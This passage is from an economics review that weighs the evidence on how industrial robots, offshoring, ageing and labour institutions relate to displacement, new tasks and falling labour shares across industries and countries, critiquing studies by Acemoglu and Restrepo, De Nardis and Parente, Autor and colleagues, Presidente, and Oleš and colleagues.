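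The pandemic is one possible explanation, because the data end in 2020. Hotels, restaurants and theatres lost much of their income that year, while government schemes helped employers keep paying staff. Labour's share of value added in these industries would have risen, and the method would count part of that rise as new tasks. Many workers in these industries are young or have little education, so the pandemic could affect the study's comparisons. Averaging over several years reduces the problem, but ending the calculation in 2019 would be a better test.

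## Does measured displacement follow automation across industries?

A negative residual can come from higher markups or bad data as well as from automation, so it needs to be compared with data that were not used to calculate it. If the residual measures changes in task content, it should fall most in industries that automated heavily according to independent sources, and rise in industries where new kinds of work appeared.

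### American industries

Acemoglu and Restrepo compare measured displacement with automation across the 61 industries in their 1987–2017 accounts. One measure of automation is growth in industrial robots per thousand workers from 1993 to 2014, adjusted for the industry's output growth. Another is the share of an industry's workers in 1990 who had routine jobs such as clerical, sales and production work. They also use the Survey of Manufacturing Technologies, which recorded in 1988 and 1993 whether firms used equipment such as computer-controlled machinery, automatic storage systems or robots. The survey covers 148 narrowly defined manufacturing industries, for which the residual runs only to 2007.

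Two of their four measures of new work use the occupations that an industry employed in 1990, recording how many of its workers were in occupations with many new job titles and how many "emerging tasks" have since been reported to O*NET, an American database of occupations, by workers in its occupations. The other two are based on occupations that are new to the industry. One is the share of its employment growth between 1990 and 2016 that came from such occupations, and the other is the percentage increase in the number of different occupations it employs.

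The table shows how the change in task content, in log points, varies with each measure. Standard errors are in brackets. R² is the share of the variation between industries that each measure accounts for on its own.

| Measure | Alone | R² | With a manufacturing indicator | Also with Chinese imports and offshoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | −1.40 (0.37) | 0.18 | −1.00 (0.34) | −1.11 (0.33) |
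| Routine jobs | −0.39 (0.12) | 0.14 | −0.24 (0.16) | −0.32 (0.16) |
| Surveyed automation technology | −0.39 (0.17) | 0.08 | – | −0.40 (0.17) |
| New job titles | +1.61 (0.52) | 0.12 | +1.34 (0.53) | +1.60 (0.54) |
| Emerging tasks | +8.42 (2.26) | 0.14 | +7.11 (2.37) | +7.73 (2.42) |
| Growth in new occupations | +2.12 (0.72) | 0.08 | +1.64 (0.67) | +1.65 (0.68) |
| Number of occupations | +0.59 (0.16) | 0.14 | +0.37 (0.21) | +0.35 (0.22) |

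An industry that added ten more robots per thousand workers than another lost about 14 log points more task content over the thirty years. An industry with a share of routine jobs ten percentage points higher lost about 4 log points more.

Taken separately, all seven measures have coefficients with the expected sign that are more than twice their standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A residual made up of random error would almost never produce this pattern. But the measures overlap, so the results are not seven independent confirmations. Factories tend to have both more robots and more routine jobs, while new job titles are more common in industries such as computer systems design.

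Each measure accounts for only 8–18% of the differences between industries. Automation could explain much more, since robots are just one kind of machine and errors in the labour shares lower R² even when the cause is correctly identified, but these results do not show that it explains the rest. The regressions also compare industries only with one another. A force that lowered the labour share by the same amount in every industry would not affect the coefficients, so they cannot show how much of the national decline came from machines.

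The robot result rests on less information than 61 separate measurements would provide. The robot data distinguish only 19 industries, which Acemoglu and Restrepo map onto their 61, so many industries share a value with others. They adjust the standard errors for this, but 19 groups is a small number for that correction.

### Manufacturing, offshoring and productivity

American manufacturing lost a lot of task content and also has most of the robots. Any other cause that lowered the labour share in factories would therefore produce a correlation between robots and the residual. Adding an indicator for manufacturing controls for the difference between manufacturing and other industries. The robot coefficient then falls by 29% but stays well over twice its standard error. The coefficient on routine jobs falls by 39%, and neither it nor the coefficient on the number of occupations remains significant.

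Acemoglu and Restrepo describe the automation results as very similar when the controls are added, which is accurate for robots but overstates the similarity for routine jobs. A rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that the manufacturing indicator alone would account for about 14% of the differences between industries, about as much as the share of routine jobs does.

The survey avoids this problem, since all 148 of its industries are in manufacturing. It also records machines that firms were using near the start of the period, so the later fall in the labour share cannot have caused their adoption. The survey may provide the cleanest of the three automation tests, although it has the lowest R².

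The last column of the table adds two measures of trade: imports of finished goods from China, and offshoring. Acemoglu and Restrepo expect the imports to have no effect on task content, because such competition shrinks an industry without changing how it produces, and they find no relationship. Offshoring, which means buying parts or services from abroad that the industry used to produce itself, is associated with a loss of task content.

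Suppose the furniture maker from earlier closes its upholstery workshop, which added $100,000 of value and paid $80,000 in wages, and buys the covers abroad for the same $100,000. Its value added drops from $600,000 to $500,000 and its wage bill from $360,000 to $280,000, so its labour share falls from 60% to 56%. With wages and capital costs unchanged, the decomposition would count nearly all of this as displacement, though no machine took over any task. (Buying the covers from an American firm would lower the furniture maker's labour share just as much, but the supplier's industry would grow and the composition effect would offset part of the loss.)

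Adding the two trade measures raises R² by 6 to 9 percentage points in the regressions that cover all 61 industries. Offshoring must account for nearly all of that increase, since Chinese imports have no relationship with task content. Robots add about 8 points once the manufacturing indicator is included, so offshoring explains roughly as much of the remaining differences between industries as robots do. The automation coefficients do not shrink when the trade measures are added, because offshoring affected different industries. Offshoring therefore does not explain the correlation with robots, but it does account for some of the displacement measured by the decomposition.

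In a further test, which bears on market power, Acemoglu and Restrepo add up the absolute values of displacement and reinstatement in each industry. They find that industries with larger changes in either direction had faster growth of output and of total factor productivity. Firms that only raised their markups would have no reason to become more productive. However, the productivity coefficient falls from 0.32 (standard error 0.15) with the manufacturing indicator to 0.23 (0.14) once the trade measures are added, and is no longer significant. A technology that lets a few efficient firms take over an industry could also raise both productivity and markups.

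### Industries in four European countries

De Nardis and Parente run a similar test for France, Germany, Italy and Spain, but they try to explain displacement between 1995 and 2015 instead of the net change in task content. Their displacement figures exclude their estimate of changes in markups. Besides routine jobs or robots, they include investment in computer hardware and software, imported intermediate goods, Chinese imports, union membership, and indicators for manufacturing and for Spain.

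The next table shows their fullest versions. Displacement is a negative number, so a negative coefficient means more displacement.

| | With routine jobs | With robots | With robots, manufacturing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine jobs | −0.552 (0.279) | – | – |
| Robots | – | −0.008 (0.012) | +0.022 (0.009) |
| Software | −0.145 (0.038) | −0.034 (0.032) | −0.091 (0.014) |
| Imported intermediates | +0.079 (0.031) | +0.060 (0.035) | +0.135 (0.043) |
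| Observations | 41 | 51 | 26 |
| R² | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.84 |

A 10-percentage-point higher share of routine jobs in an industry is associated with 5.5 log points more displacement, and a doubling of its software capital with about 10 log points more. The routine-jobs result is only just significant at the 10% level, and on its own the share of routine jobs has no significant relationship with displacement. The share is also measured in the early 2010s, near the end of the period, when industries that had automated early may have had few routine jobs left. That would weaken the measured relationship.

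Robots have no clear relationship with displacement. De Nardis and Parente suggest that this is because the robot counts cover industrial robots, while much of the European displacement took place in services. The counts for individual service industries are partly guesswork, because the source doesn't specify how some robots are used, and De Nardis and Parente distribute these among industries according to investment in machinery.

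The results for manufacturers, whose robots the data do cover, do not support the idea that missing data on services are the problem. If they were, manufacturing industries with faster robot growth should have had more displacement. Instead, the robot coefficient turns positive, which means they had less. This result is not reliable either, because the regression estimates eight numbers from 26 observations, and the coefficient is close to zero in the versions with fewer controls. The software results also do not support the services explanation, since software has a steadier relationship with displacement among manufacturers than across all industries.

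How they measure robots may matter more. Acemoglu and Restrepo use robots per thousand workers, while De Nardis and Parente use the logarithm of growth in the number of robots. On the growth measure, a clothing industry that goes from 2 robots to 20 has automated as much as a car industry that goes from 2,000 to 20,000. Growth rates are often highest in industries with the fewest robots, so this measure could easily miss an effect that depends on how many robots there are.

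The sample is also too small to rule out a substantial effect. The regression uses only 51 of a possible 136 observations (34 industries in each of four countries). If one industry's stock of robots grew ten times as much as another's, the estimate is consistent with anything from about 7 log points more displacement in that industry to 4 log points less. So the European results neither confirm nor contradict the American ones on robots.

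In the full sample, the software coefficient falls by three-quarters and loses significance when the robot variable replaces the routine-jobs variable. This change also adds ten observations, so either the different variable or the different industries could explain the drop. De Nardis and Parente call software highly significant in an intermediate version of the robot regression, but the coefficient there is only 1.9 times its standard error. Their evidence for software is strongest within manufacturing.

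European industries that imported a growing share of their inputs had less displacement, which is the opposite of the American result for offshoring. De Nardis and Parente interpret this as a favourable effect of competition. It could also be an accounting effect. If imported inputs become more expensive and firms cannot raise their own prices, profits shrink and labour's share of value added rises, even if there is no change in who does which task.

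They also find no relationship with union membership and take this as indirect support for the assumption that bargaining does not affect the residual. The test is weak because their membership figures are national, and they create differences between industries only by weighting those figures by employment.

### New job titles as a direct measure

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) built a much longer record of new work and estimated that about 60% of Americans in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They compared successive editions of the index that the US Census Bureau uses to classify the job descriptions people write on census forms, and removed titles that only reworded old ones. When coders repeatedly meet a title they cannot place, managers decide whether it is common and distinct enough to add to the index. "Artificial intelligence specialist" was added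 in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010.

They then used the text of American patents to measure two kinds of technology. A patent counts as automation if it resembles the tasks in an occupation's official description, because the invention may do what the worker does. For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine matches mail handlers. A patent counts as augmentation if it resembles the occupation's job titles, because the invention may improve what the worker produces or create demand for new expertise. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matches the occupation that includes nail technicians.

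Occupations with 10% more augmentation patents gained about 2% more new job titles over a decade. Automation patents had no clear effect after controlling for augmentation patents. The results are similar when Autor and colleagues use only the variation in patents that follows from scientific breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it less likely that growing occupations simply attract both patents and new titles. This is good evidence for the model's basic distinction between technologies that take over tasks and those that create new ones.

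New titles are weaker evidence of a rise in Γ, because new work is often a specialised form of an existing activity, as Autor and colleagues note. People recommended wine in restaurants long before "sommelier" entered the index. The number of people in new titles is also uncertain, because the Census Bureau does not count workers by detailed title. The estimates assume that an occupation's workers are spread evenly across its titles, but a check against complete 1940 records suggests that new titles have fewer workers than this implies.

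Changes in demand can also create job titles without any new technology. Autor and colleagues find that occupations gained more titles when an ageing population raised demand for their services, and fewer when they faced competition from Chinese imports. The import result is hard to reconcile with the American industry regressions, where Chinese imports have no relationship with task content. If new titles measured reinstatement, import competition should have reduced it. Perhaps falling demand discourages both automation and new work, as the model in *New Frontiers* predicts, and the two effects cancel in the net residual.

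The patent measures also predict an occupation's wage bill. Over a decade, 10% more augmentation patents raised it by about 0.4%, and 10% more automation patents lowered it by about 0.3%. Both effects appear inside and outside manufacturing, which helps fill a gap in the robot evidence, since most measured American displacement happened outside factories.

However, these estimates compare occupations within the same industry, so they exclude changes that affected the whole industry. They show that pay moves towards occupations with new work, but the industry's labour share could still fall if profits grew faster than pay. The comparison of groups of workers by Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) has the same limitation. Studies of employment don't test the residual either, since Hötte and colleagues count a study as support for reinstatement if technology increased the employment of even one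 group of workers.

The four correlations in Acemoglu and Restrepo's table are therefore the only direct link between new work and industries' task content. They justify expecting more new work, on average, in industries with a positive residual. They are too weak to show that new tasks explain a particular gain, such as Britain's in the late 1990s or Italy's after 2008, where exchange rates or a recession could have raised the labour share instead.

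### Automation and new work in the same occupations

*New Frontiers* also provides evidence on the sign rule, which assumes that an industry either automates or creates new tasks in any five-year period. Occupations' exposure to automation patents correlates with their exposure to augmentation patents, at 0.63 for 1940–1980 and 0.74 for 1980–2018. People who assembled electrical equipment after 1980, for instance, were highly exposed to both, while the clergy were exposed to neither.

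Some of this correlation may arise because the text matching cannot cleanly separate the two kinds of patent. The data also describe occupations over four decades, not industries over five years. Still, an industry that employs many workers in heavily exposed occupations is probably losing and gaining tasks at the same time, in which case the published figures for displacement and reinstatement are both too low.

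Job titles alone are not enough to correct the figures. The Census Bureau adds new titles to its index but rarely removes old ones, so the index doesn't show which work has disappeared.

Between 1940 and 1980, 10% more augmentation patents were associated with 2.6% more new job titles per decade, compared with only 1.4% more after 1980. Autor and colleagues also find that automation patents reduced demand for labour more strongly in the later period, while augmentation patents did not raise it more strongly. Both findings fit Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of faster displacement and weaker reinstatement, and neither relies on labour share data. But Autor and colleagues warn that their measures of exposure have no natural scale. A patent from 1950 and one from 2010 may not represent the same amount of technology, so the comparison over time is less secure than the comparison between occupations.

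## Robot density and differences between countries

American industries that added more robots lost more task content, but this pattern does not explain why Sweden lost task content while France did not. Lábaj and Vitáloš compare the growth of robot density (industrial robots in use per thousand workers) with displacement and reinstatement in ten European countries and the United States. Where robot density rose more, displacement was larger and net task content fell further. Reinstatement showed no relation to robots.

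Comparisons of robot use between countries usually rely on data from the International Federation of Robotics, which collects figures from almost all robot manufacturers. The international standard defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine that moves along at least three axes and can do more than one job. A large welding arm and a small assembly arm each count as one robot. The Federation estimates that the world's stock of industrial robots grew from about 680,000 in 1997 to 1.77 million in 2016.

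The result is a simple correlation that does not control for other differences between the countries. With only eleven countries, a correlation must exceed about 0.6 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and one or two unusual countries can make a correlation appear or disappear. The finding on reinstatement is even less certain, because a measured correlation of zero would be consistent with a true one anywhere between about −0.6 and +0.6.

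Some countries fit the pattern badly. In 2017 Germany had nearly three times as many robots per person in the labour force as the United States, but its displacement was only slightly larger, at 14.5% against 12.8%. The Netherlands had fewer robots than either and more displacement than both, at 15.7%. (These are levels, and Germany already had many robots in the 1990s, so the fit with growth in density may be better.)

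In their follow-up study, *Automation and Labor Demand*, Lábaj and Vitáloš (2021) add controls for information and communication technology (ICT), manufacturing's share of the economy and trade unions, and separate robots by what they do. They find that displacement is significantly related to robots that weld and solder and to those that dispense materials such as paint or glue, but the results for other types are mixed. In their *Guest Editors' Introduction*, Baumöhl and Výrost (2021) list the other types as handling, processing and assembly robots, and add that displacement was also larger where IT density was higher.

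It is odd that only some types of robot matter, because a robot that loads a machine replaces human work as directly as one that welds. Welding and painting robots are typical of car factories, so the result may partly reflect other changes in car making, which a control for manufacturing as a whole would not remove. Testing several types in so few countries also makes it more likely that one will look important by chance.

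### How much of the difference robots could explain

If robots are related only to displacement, they can explain only the part of the differences between countries that comes from displacement. The published country table is enough to calculate that part. Write D for displacement, as a negative number, and R for reinstatement. The variance of D + R measures how far countries lie from their average, and it splits into two shares that add up to one:

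Displacement's share = Cov(D, D + R) / Var(D + R)

Reinstatement's share = Cov(R, D + R) / Var(D + R)

Covariance (Cov) measures how closely two quantities move together. Across the eleven countries between 1997 and 2016, displacement accounts for 56% of the differences in net task content and reinstatement for 44%. Lábaj and Vitáloš do not report these shares. Using their published net changes instead of D + R gives 57% and 49%, which total 106% because the published figures do not add up exactly.

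The split is sensitive to which countries are included. Displacement's share rises to 68% without the United Kingdom, whose large reinstatement is doubtful, and falls to 45% without France, which had unusually little displacement. Reinstatement therefore accounts for between about a third and just over half of the differences, and nobody has found what explains it.

The clearest example is Finland and the United States, where robots explain none of the gap in reinstatement. Reinstatement was 14.7% in Finland and 6.7% in the United States, although displacement was similar and both countries had about 1.6 robots per thousand people in the labour force in 2017.

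Robots would explain 56% of the differences only if they predicted displacement perfectly. A more realistic figure needs an estimate of how much displacement each robot causes. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of American industries, one more robot per thousand workers was associated with a loss of 1.4 log points of task content. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) reports data on 31 OECD countries, across which the annual increase in robots per thousand industrial workers had a standard deviation of 0.19. Over nineteen years, a difference of one standard deviation adds up to 3.6 robots per thousand workers, which corresponds to a loss of about 5 log points of task content in industry. If industry accounts for 30% of the wage bill, the effect on the whole economy is about 1.5 log points.

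The standard deviation of displacement across the eleven countries is 3.6 points. On these numbers, robots would account for less than a fifth of the variance in displacement and about a tenth of the variance in net task content. Both shares are only orders of magnitude, because the calculation applies an American estimate to other countries and ignores any effect of robots on industries that do not use them.

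Each country's change in labour share is the growth in its wage bill per head minus the growth in its output per head. The same method then splits the differences between countries.

| Differences between countries in | Displacement | Reinstatement | Other terms and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net task content (D + R) | 56% | 44% | – |
| Change in the labour share | 45% | 39% | 16% |

So even a perfect explanation of displacement would account for less than half of the differences in how labour shares changed. The percentages in the first two columns of the bottom row are large partly because the method calculates task content from labour shares. None of these percentages apply to the level of the labour share, which differs between countries for other reasons too, such as the number of self-employed people.

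### Industry mix and labour costs

Robots and falling task content could also be correlated because something else drives both. Judging this requires knowing why some countries bought more robots than others. Price is an unlikely reason. Presidente (2020), in *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, cites evidence from six large economies that robots cost about the same across countries.

A country's robot density depends heavily on its industry mix, because car making uses almost half of the robots in the OECD. According to *The impact of industrial robots on the EU economy*, a policy brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), 27% of the European Union's robots are in the German car industry. Suppose car makers use 100 robots per thousand employees and all other firms use one. A country with 2% of its workers in car making then has about 3 robots per thousand workers,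 and a country with 0.5% has about 1.5, even though firms in the same industry are equally automated in both countries.

A country with many car factories is also exposed to other changes in car making. If its manufacturers move parts production abroad, the labour share can fall, as it did for the furniture maker that closed its upholstery workshop. Robot density would then be associated with lost task content that robots did not cause.

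But industry mix cannot be the only reason countries differ in robot use. Within car making, Presidente reports 5 robots per thousand employees in Ireland, 40 in the Netherlands and roughly 100 in Belgium, France, Japan and South Korea. In electronics, Japan and South Korea had almost 80 robots per thousand employees in 2013, while other OECD countries had 15 or fewer.

Zeira's model suggests that labour costs explain the differences in robot density, since a machine saves more money where it replaces a more expensive worker. Bachmann, Gonschor and colleagues (2022) make the same argument for 16 European countries in *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe*. Yet Slovakia had slightly more robots per person in the labour force in 2017 than Sweden, although its labour costs in 2004 were among the lowest of the 16 and Sweden's were among the highest. Foreign car makers have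 built large factories in Slovakia, so the type of production probably mattered more than wages.

If σ is below 1, high labour costs also raise the labour share directly, which would hide some of the robots' effect. The decomposition accounts for this, unlike a direct comparison of robot density with labour shares.

The effect of a robot may also differ from country to country. Bachmann and colleagues followed workers between 2000 and 2017 and found that, on average, exposure to robots slightly reduced job losses and slightly increased the chance of finding work. The reduction in job losses was larger in countries where labour costs were initially low or average. In the European Union, Bosone and Giudici found that more robots were associated with higher employment in sectors that started without robots or invested little in ICT, but with lower employment in sectors that already had some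 robots and invested heavily in ICT.

These results concern jobs rather than labour shares, but they are a reason to distrust a single line fitted to eleven countries, which assumes that an extra robot has the same effect in Slovakia as in Sweden.

### Labour institutions

Strong unions and legal protections can make labour expensive in a particular way. In Presidente's model, a firm buys its equipment first and then bargains with workers over pay. Equipment that is useless elsewhere weakens the firm's position, because it loses that money if the workers walk out. Economists call this a holdup problem. The wage is

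w = β × [revenue − (1 − φ) × cost of capital]

where β is the workers' bargaining power, between zero and one, and φ is the fraction of the capital cost that the firm cannot recover.

Suppose a worker and a machine bring in $100,000 a year, the machine costs $40,000, and the worker's bargaining power, β, is 0.5. If the firm could recover the whole cost of the machine, the wage would be $30,000 and the firm would keep $30,000. If it could recover nothing, the wage would be $50,000 and the firm would keep $10,000. If β were 0.7 in the second case, the wage would be $70,000 and the firm would lose $10,000, so it would not buy the machine. Strong bargaining power therefore discourages investment in equipment that needs workers, but encourages investment in robots that replace them, because the firm does not have to bargain over the revenue the robots produce.

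To test this, Presidente relates the growth in robots per thousand workers from 1995 to 2013 in up to 53 countries to their labour institutions in 1994. The regressions control for income, population, schooling, the initial number of robots, OECD membership and ageing. Robots grew faster in countries with stronger constitutional labour rights, stronger employee representation and wider coverage by union agreements. In the OECD countries, higher union membership, by as much as the difference between Italy and the United States, was associated with an additional increase of 0.3 robots per thousand workers over 18 years. The average in 2013 was 0.8 robots per thousand workers.

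The paper overstates its result when it says that institutions explain up to a third of the variation in robot adoption. The highest figure, 34%, is for constitutional labour rights in the 35 OECD countries. Leaving that variable out reduces the model's explanatory power by 34%, but the whole model explains only about half of the variation after adjusting for its number of variables. Labour rights therefore add roughly 17 percentage points to the share of variation explained.

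The next table shows how much each variable explains on its own, as a percentage of the variation that remains after the other controls, excluding ageing.

| Variable | 46 countries | 35 OECD countries |
|---|---|---|
| Expected ageing | 23 | 33 |
| Constitutional labour rights | 16 | 29 |
| Strong employee representation | 17 | 26 |
| Union coverage | 4 | 11 |
| Union membership | 0.2 | 2 |

Union membership and coverage measure more directly how many workers unions reach, but they explain much less than the legal measures. Labour rights and employee representation tend to be weaker in English-speaking countries than in continental Europe, so the legal measures may reflect other differences between the two groups, such as the size of manufacturing, which these regressions do not control for. Robot density is measured here as robots per worker across the whole economy, so a country with a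 relatively large manufacturing sector will tend to have a higher density whatever its labour laws.

Presidente also uses data on strikes. When semiconductors became cheaper, a proxy for cheaper robots, robot purchases grew more in industries with more strikes, more strikers or more days lost to strikes. All three measures tend to be higher in large industries, which would also buy more additional robots when prices fall. A fourth measure, days lost per worker, adjusts for size and shows no relationship. Presidente suggests that it is badly measured, but the other three may also mostly reflect industry size.

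A revised paper with the same title, *Institutions, Holdup and Automation* (Presidente, 2022), has a better test because it compares industries within the same country. Holdup should matter most where equipment is hard to resell, and Presidente measures this difficulty by how little second-hand equipment each American industry bought in 1994. In industries well above average on this measure, three of the four institutional variables are associated with an extra 0.2 to 0.4 robots per thousand employees each year, though only employee representation is significant at the 5% level. Union membership again shows no relationship. Car making ranks among the highest on the measure and uses the most robots, so it probably has a large influence on the result. Presidente warns that the evidence is not necessarily causal.

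If workers' bargaining power leads firms to adopt robots, the link between robots and labour shares is harder to interpret. Countries with higher labour shares in 1994 later added more robots. Presidente sees this as firms trying to win back income from workers, in which case the robots would help reduce the labour share. But an unusually high labour share can also fall because unions weaken, governments reform the labour market or profits recover after a bad year. The countries that added the most robots would then show the largest falls even if robots had no effect. Germany fits both explanations, since it added many robots in the same years as its labour-market reforms and wage restraint.

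### Ageing

Acemoglu and Restrepo think demography is a major reason why robot density differs between countries. Workers aged between 21 and 55 do most of the manual work in factories, so when this group shrinks relative to older people, production workers become scarce and firms have more to gain from machines. In 2014 South Korea had 19.7 robots per thousand industrial workers, Germany had 17.1 and Japan had 13.8, and all three were ageing quickly. The United States had 8.4.

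Acemoglu and Restrepo compare 60 countries between 1993 and 2014. They measure ageing as the expected change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people over 56 to those aged 21 to 55. On its own, ageing explains 35% of the variation in robot adoption. In their introduction, they also give a figure of "close to a half" for robots and other automation technologies. They estimate that the gap in robot adoption between the United States and Germany would have been half as large if the United States had been ageing as fast as Germany.

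Several checks in the paper support an effect of ageing on robot adoption. Current and future ageing predicts robot adoption, while past ageing does not. Countries that aged faster also imported more of other automated equipment, such as numerically controlled machines, but not more computers or manual machine tools, so ageing is less likely to be a proxy for a general tendency to invest. The results are similar when ageing is predicted from birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which later robot adoption cannot have influenced. Controlling for the initial number of robots and the size of manufacturing reduces the estimated effect by about a fifth, but it remains significant.

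The evidence for ageing is stronger than the evidence for institutions, but the two explanations are largely compatible. The effect of ageing remains after controlling for union bargaining and employment protection, and in Presidente's OECD regressions ageing and institutions both matter. Their contributions cannot be added, however, because the 35% is a share of all the variation among 60 countries, while the 34% is a share of one model's explanatory power among 35 countries. The two papers also measure robot density differently. Acemoglu and Restrepo divide robots by industrial workers, so their figures depend less on the size of a country's manufacturing sector.

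The most useful finding on labour shares is that, between 1995 and 2007, ageing was associated with a fall in the labour share in the industries best suited to automation, relative to other industries, and with a rise in their productivity. This is what one would expect if ageing led firms to adopt robots and the robots took over tasks. Like other comparisons between industries, it does not show how the labour share of the whole country changed.

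Ageing can also support the labour share, because scarcer workers earn higher wages and because, as Autor and colleagues found, an ageing population can create new work. Both effects would partly offset the effect of robots in the countries that age fastest. Comparing robots and labour shares across countries could therefore understate how much robots reduce the labour share, whereas weakening unions or the offshoring of car parts would lead the comparison to overstate it.

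According to MIT News, German firms more often used robots to fill in for workers they lacked, while in the United States robots more often displaced employed workers. This difference matters for employment but does not show up in the decomposition, because a robot that takes over a welder's tasks lowers labour's task content by the same amount whether the welder retired or was laid off.

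## Robots and the labour share in panels of countries and industries

Eleven countries are too few to separate the effect of robots from other differences between the countries. Several economists have therefore used panels, which follow the same industries in many countries over many years. *Robots and the Wedge between Wages and Productivity* (Oleš, Prettner and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 industries in 23 European countries from 1995 to 2020, with more than 8,000 observations.

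### What a panel adds

Suppose the labour share falls by 8% in German car making and by 3% in German food processing, while in Italy it falls by 4% and 2%. German car makers installed many robots, Italian car makers installed fewer, and food processors in both countries installed almost none. Comparing the two industries within each country removes any cause that affected both equally, such as national wage restraint or a revision of the accounts, and leaves a gap of 5 points in Germany and 2 in Italy. Comparing the two gaps also removes any cause that affected car making equally in both countries, and leaves 3 points. Something other than robots may still explain those 3 points, but it must have affected German car making in particular.

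Most published studies use a regression that is less strict than this example:

ln s_ict = β ln r_ict + a_i + b_c + d_t + error

Here s is the labour share of industry i in country c and year t, r is the number of robots per thousand workers, and a, b and d are constants for each industry, country and year respectively. The country constant removes only permanent differences between countries, so the effect of a labour-market reform halfway through the period stays in the data.

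A panel also contains less information than its number of observations suggests. German car making appears 26 times in a panel of 26 years and changes little from one year to the next. Economists allow for this by treating observations from the same country or industry as related when they calculate standard errors, but 23 countries and 14 industries are few for this correction.

A panel does not by itself show the direction of causation. If strong unions raise the labour share and also encourage firms to buy robots, as in Presidente's model, the labour share and robot use will move together even if robots have no effect on pay. Oleš and colleagues therefore use robot density in the United States, South Korea and New Zealand as an instrumental variable. They predict each European industry's robot density from that of the same industry in those three countries, then relate the predictions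 to European wages and productivity. The prediction for German car makers reflects only the part of their robot use that moves with robot use by car makers abroad, so a German strike or wage agreement should not influence it.

The method assumes that robots abroad are related to European labour shares only through European robots. This assumption would fail if car makers everywhere moved parts production to cheaper countries or bought better software while they were installing robots. The instrumental-variable estimate of the effect of robots would then include the effects of those changes.

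### Robots, productivity and wages in Europe

Oleš and colleagues do not use the labour share as their outcome. They use the "wedge" between productivity and pay, which is value added per worker divided by the wage. If the wage is total pay divided by the same number of workers, then

(value added / workers) / (pay / workers) = value added / pay = 1 / labour share

The wedge is the inverse of the labour share, so a labour share of 55% corresponds to a wedge of 1.82, and a 1% rise in the wedge means a fall of about 1% in the labour share.

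This equality can fail for two reasons. First, if value added is divided by the number of people at work but pay only by the number of employees, the wedge is the inverse of a labour share that credits the self-employed with an employee's pay. Second, and more importantly, value added and the wage may be deflated by different price indices. Suppose an industry's prices fall by 10% relative to consumer prices while its value added and pay in current money stay the same. If value added is deflated by the industry's own price index and the wage by consumer prices, the wedge rises by 11% with no change in the labour share. Deflating both by the same index avoids this problem. Oleš and colleagues call the wage real without specifying its index, which could matter because robots may well lower the prices of the goods they make.

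The table shows their estimates of the percentage change in the wedge when robot density rises by one log unit, which multiplies it by about 2.7. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Method | All 14 industries | 9 manufacturing industries |
|---|---|---|
| No instrument | 0.72 (0.33) | 0.86 (0.28) |
| No instrument, year constants | 0.64 (0.27) | 0.75 (0.28) |
| No instrument, year constants and controls | 0.74 (0.33) | 0.80 (0.34) |
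| Instrument | 0.69 (0.48) | 0.92 (0.45) |
| Instrument, weighted by value added | 0.69 (0.20) | 0.88 (0.33) |
| Instrument, controls | 0.62 (0.64) | 0.89 (0.63) |
| Instrument, controls, weighted by value added | 1.00 (0.30) | −0.70 (0.50) |

The effects are small. At 0.64, doubling an industry's robot density raises the wedge by 0.44%, which would lower a labour share of 55% by about a quarter of a percentage point. A tenfold increase would lower it by about 0.8 points. (Oleš and colleagues write that they expect a coefficient above 1, but their model only implies one above zero.)

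Without the instrument, the estimates are positive and mostly significant at the 5% level. They are weaker when Oleš and colleagues also control for how routine each industry's work is. With all industries included, the coefficient then ranges from 0.39 to 0.70 and is no longer significant at the 5% level. It weakens less in manufacturing, but the control captures little there, because occupation data are missing for individual manufacturing industries and all of them get the same value in a given country and year.

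The controls in the table are the imported share of purchased inputs and a ratio of capital to labour. Industries that import more of their inputs tend to have a smaller wedge, and therefore a higher labour share. De Nardis and Parente found the same in four European countries, although offshoring in the United States is associated with a loss of task content. The capital measure is doubtful. The paper describes it as investment per worker, which is not the same as the stock of capital. Its values also range from 4 to almost 90,000, which suggests that amounts in different national currencies were not converted to a common one.

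Oleš and colleagues interpret the instrumental-variable estimates as support for a causal effect, though they advise caution. Three of the eight estimates are significant at the 5% level, and the last one for manufacturing has the opposite sign. A more serious problem is that these regressions leave out year constants. When they are included, the foreign data barely predict robot use across the 14 European industries. The instrument therefore works mainly because robot numbers rose nearly everywhere between 1995 and 2020. Anything else that rose over the same years and widened the wedge, such as markups, would look like an effect of robots. The estimates without the instrument are less exposed to this problem because half of the versions include year constants, but they are open to reverse causation.

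Separate constants for industries and countries do not remove permanent differences specific to one industry in one country. If Slovak car plants have always paid workers an unusually small share of value added and have always had unusually many robots, this pushes the regression towards finding that robots widen the wedge, even if neither the share nor the number of robots ever changed. A separate constant for each industry in each country would remove these differences.

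The coefficients are slightly larger for manufacturing than for the full sample, and Oleš and colleagues conclude that the link is stronger there. But the difference is only 0.11 to 0.14 in the simplest versions, less than half a standard error. The study has no separate estimate for services and could hardly provide one, because the only industries it covers besides manufacturing are farming, mining, utilities, construction and education. It leaves out shops, banks, hospitals, hotels and transport, although much of the measured displacement in Europe and the United States happened in services.

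### How good are the robot data?

For many countries, the International Federation of Robotics has no breakdown by industry for part of the period from 1995 to 2005. Oleš and colleagues fill the gap by applying the first available breakdown to each earlier year's total. If that breakdown puts 40% of a country's robots in car making, they assume that car making had 40% in every earlier year too. Acemoglu and Restrepo used the same method in earlier work.

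For those years, the logarithm of an industry's robot density is

ln r_ict = ln (industry's fixed share) + ln (country's robots) − ln (industry's workers)

The number of robots grows at the same rate in all of a country's industries, so changes in robot density differ between industries only when changes in employment do. A textile industry that loses half its workers doubles its robot density relative to an industry with stable employment, even if it has bought no robots. Firms in shrinking industries may also be cutting pay or closing their least profitable plants, so these changes in density can be positively or negatively correlated with the labour share.

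Some robots in the data also have no industry recorded. Oleš and colleagues distribute these among the 14 industries in fixed proportions. This keeps each country's total correct but adds more estimated figures to the industry data. Random errors in such estimates usually push a coefficient towards zero.

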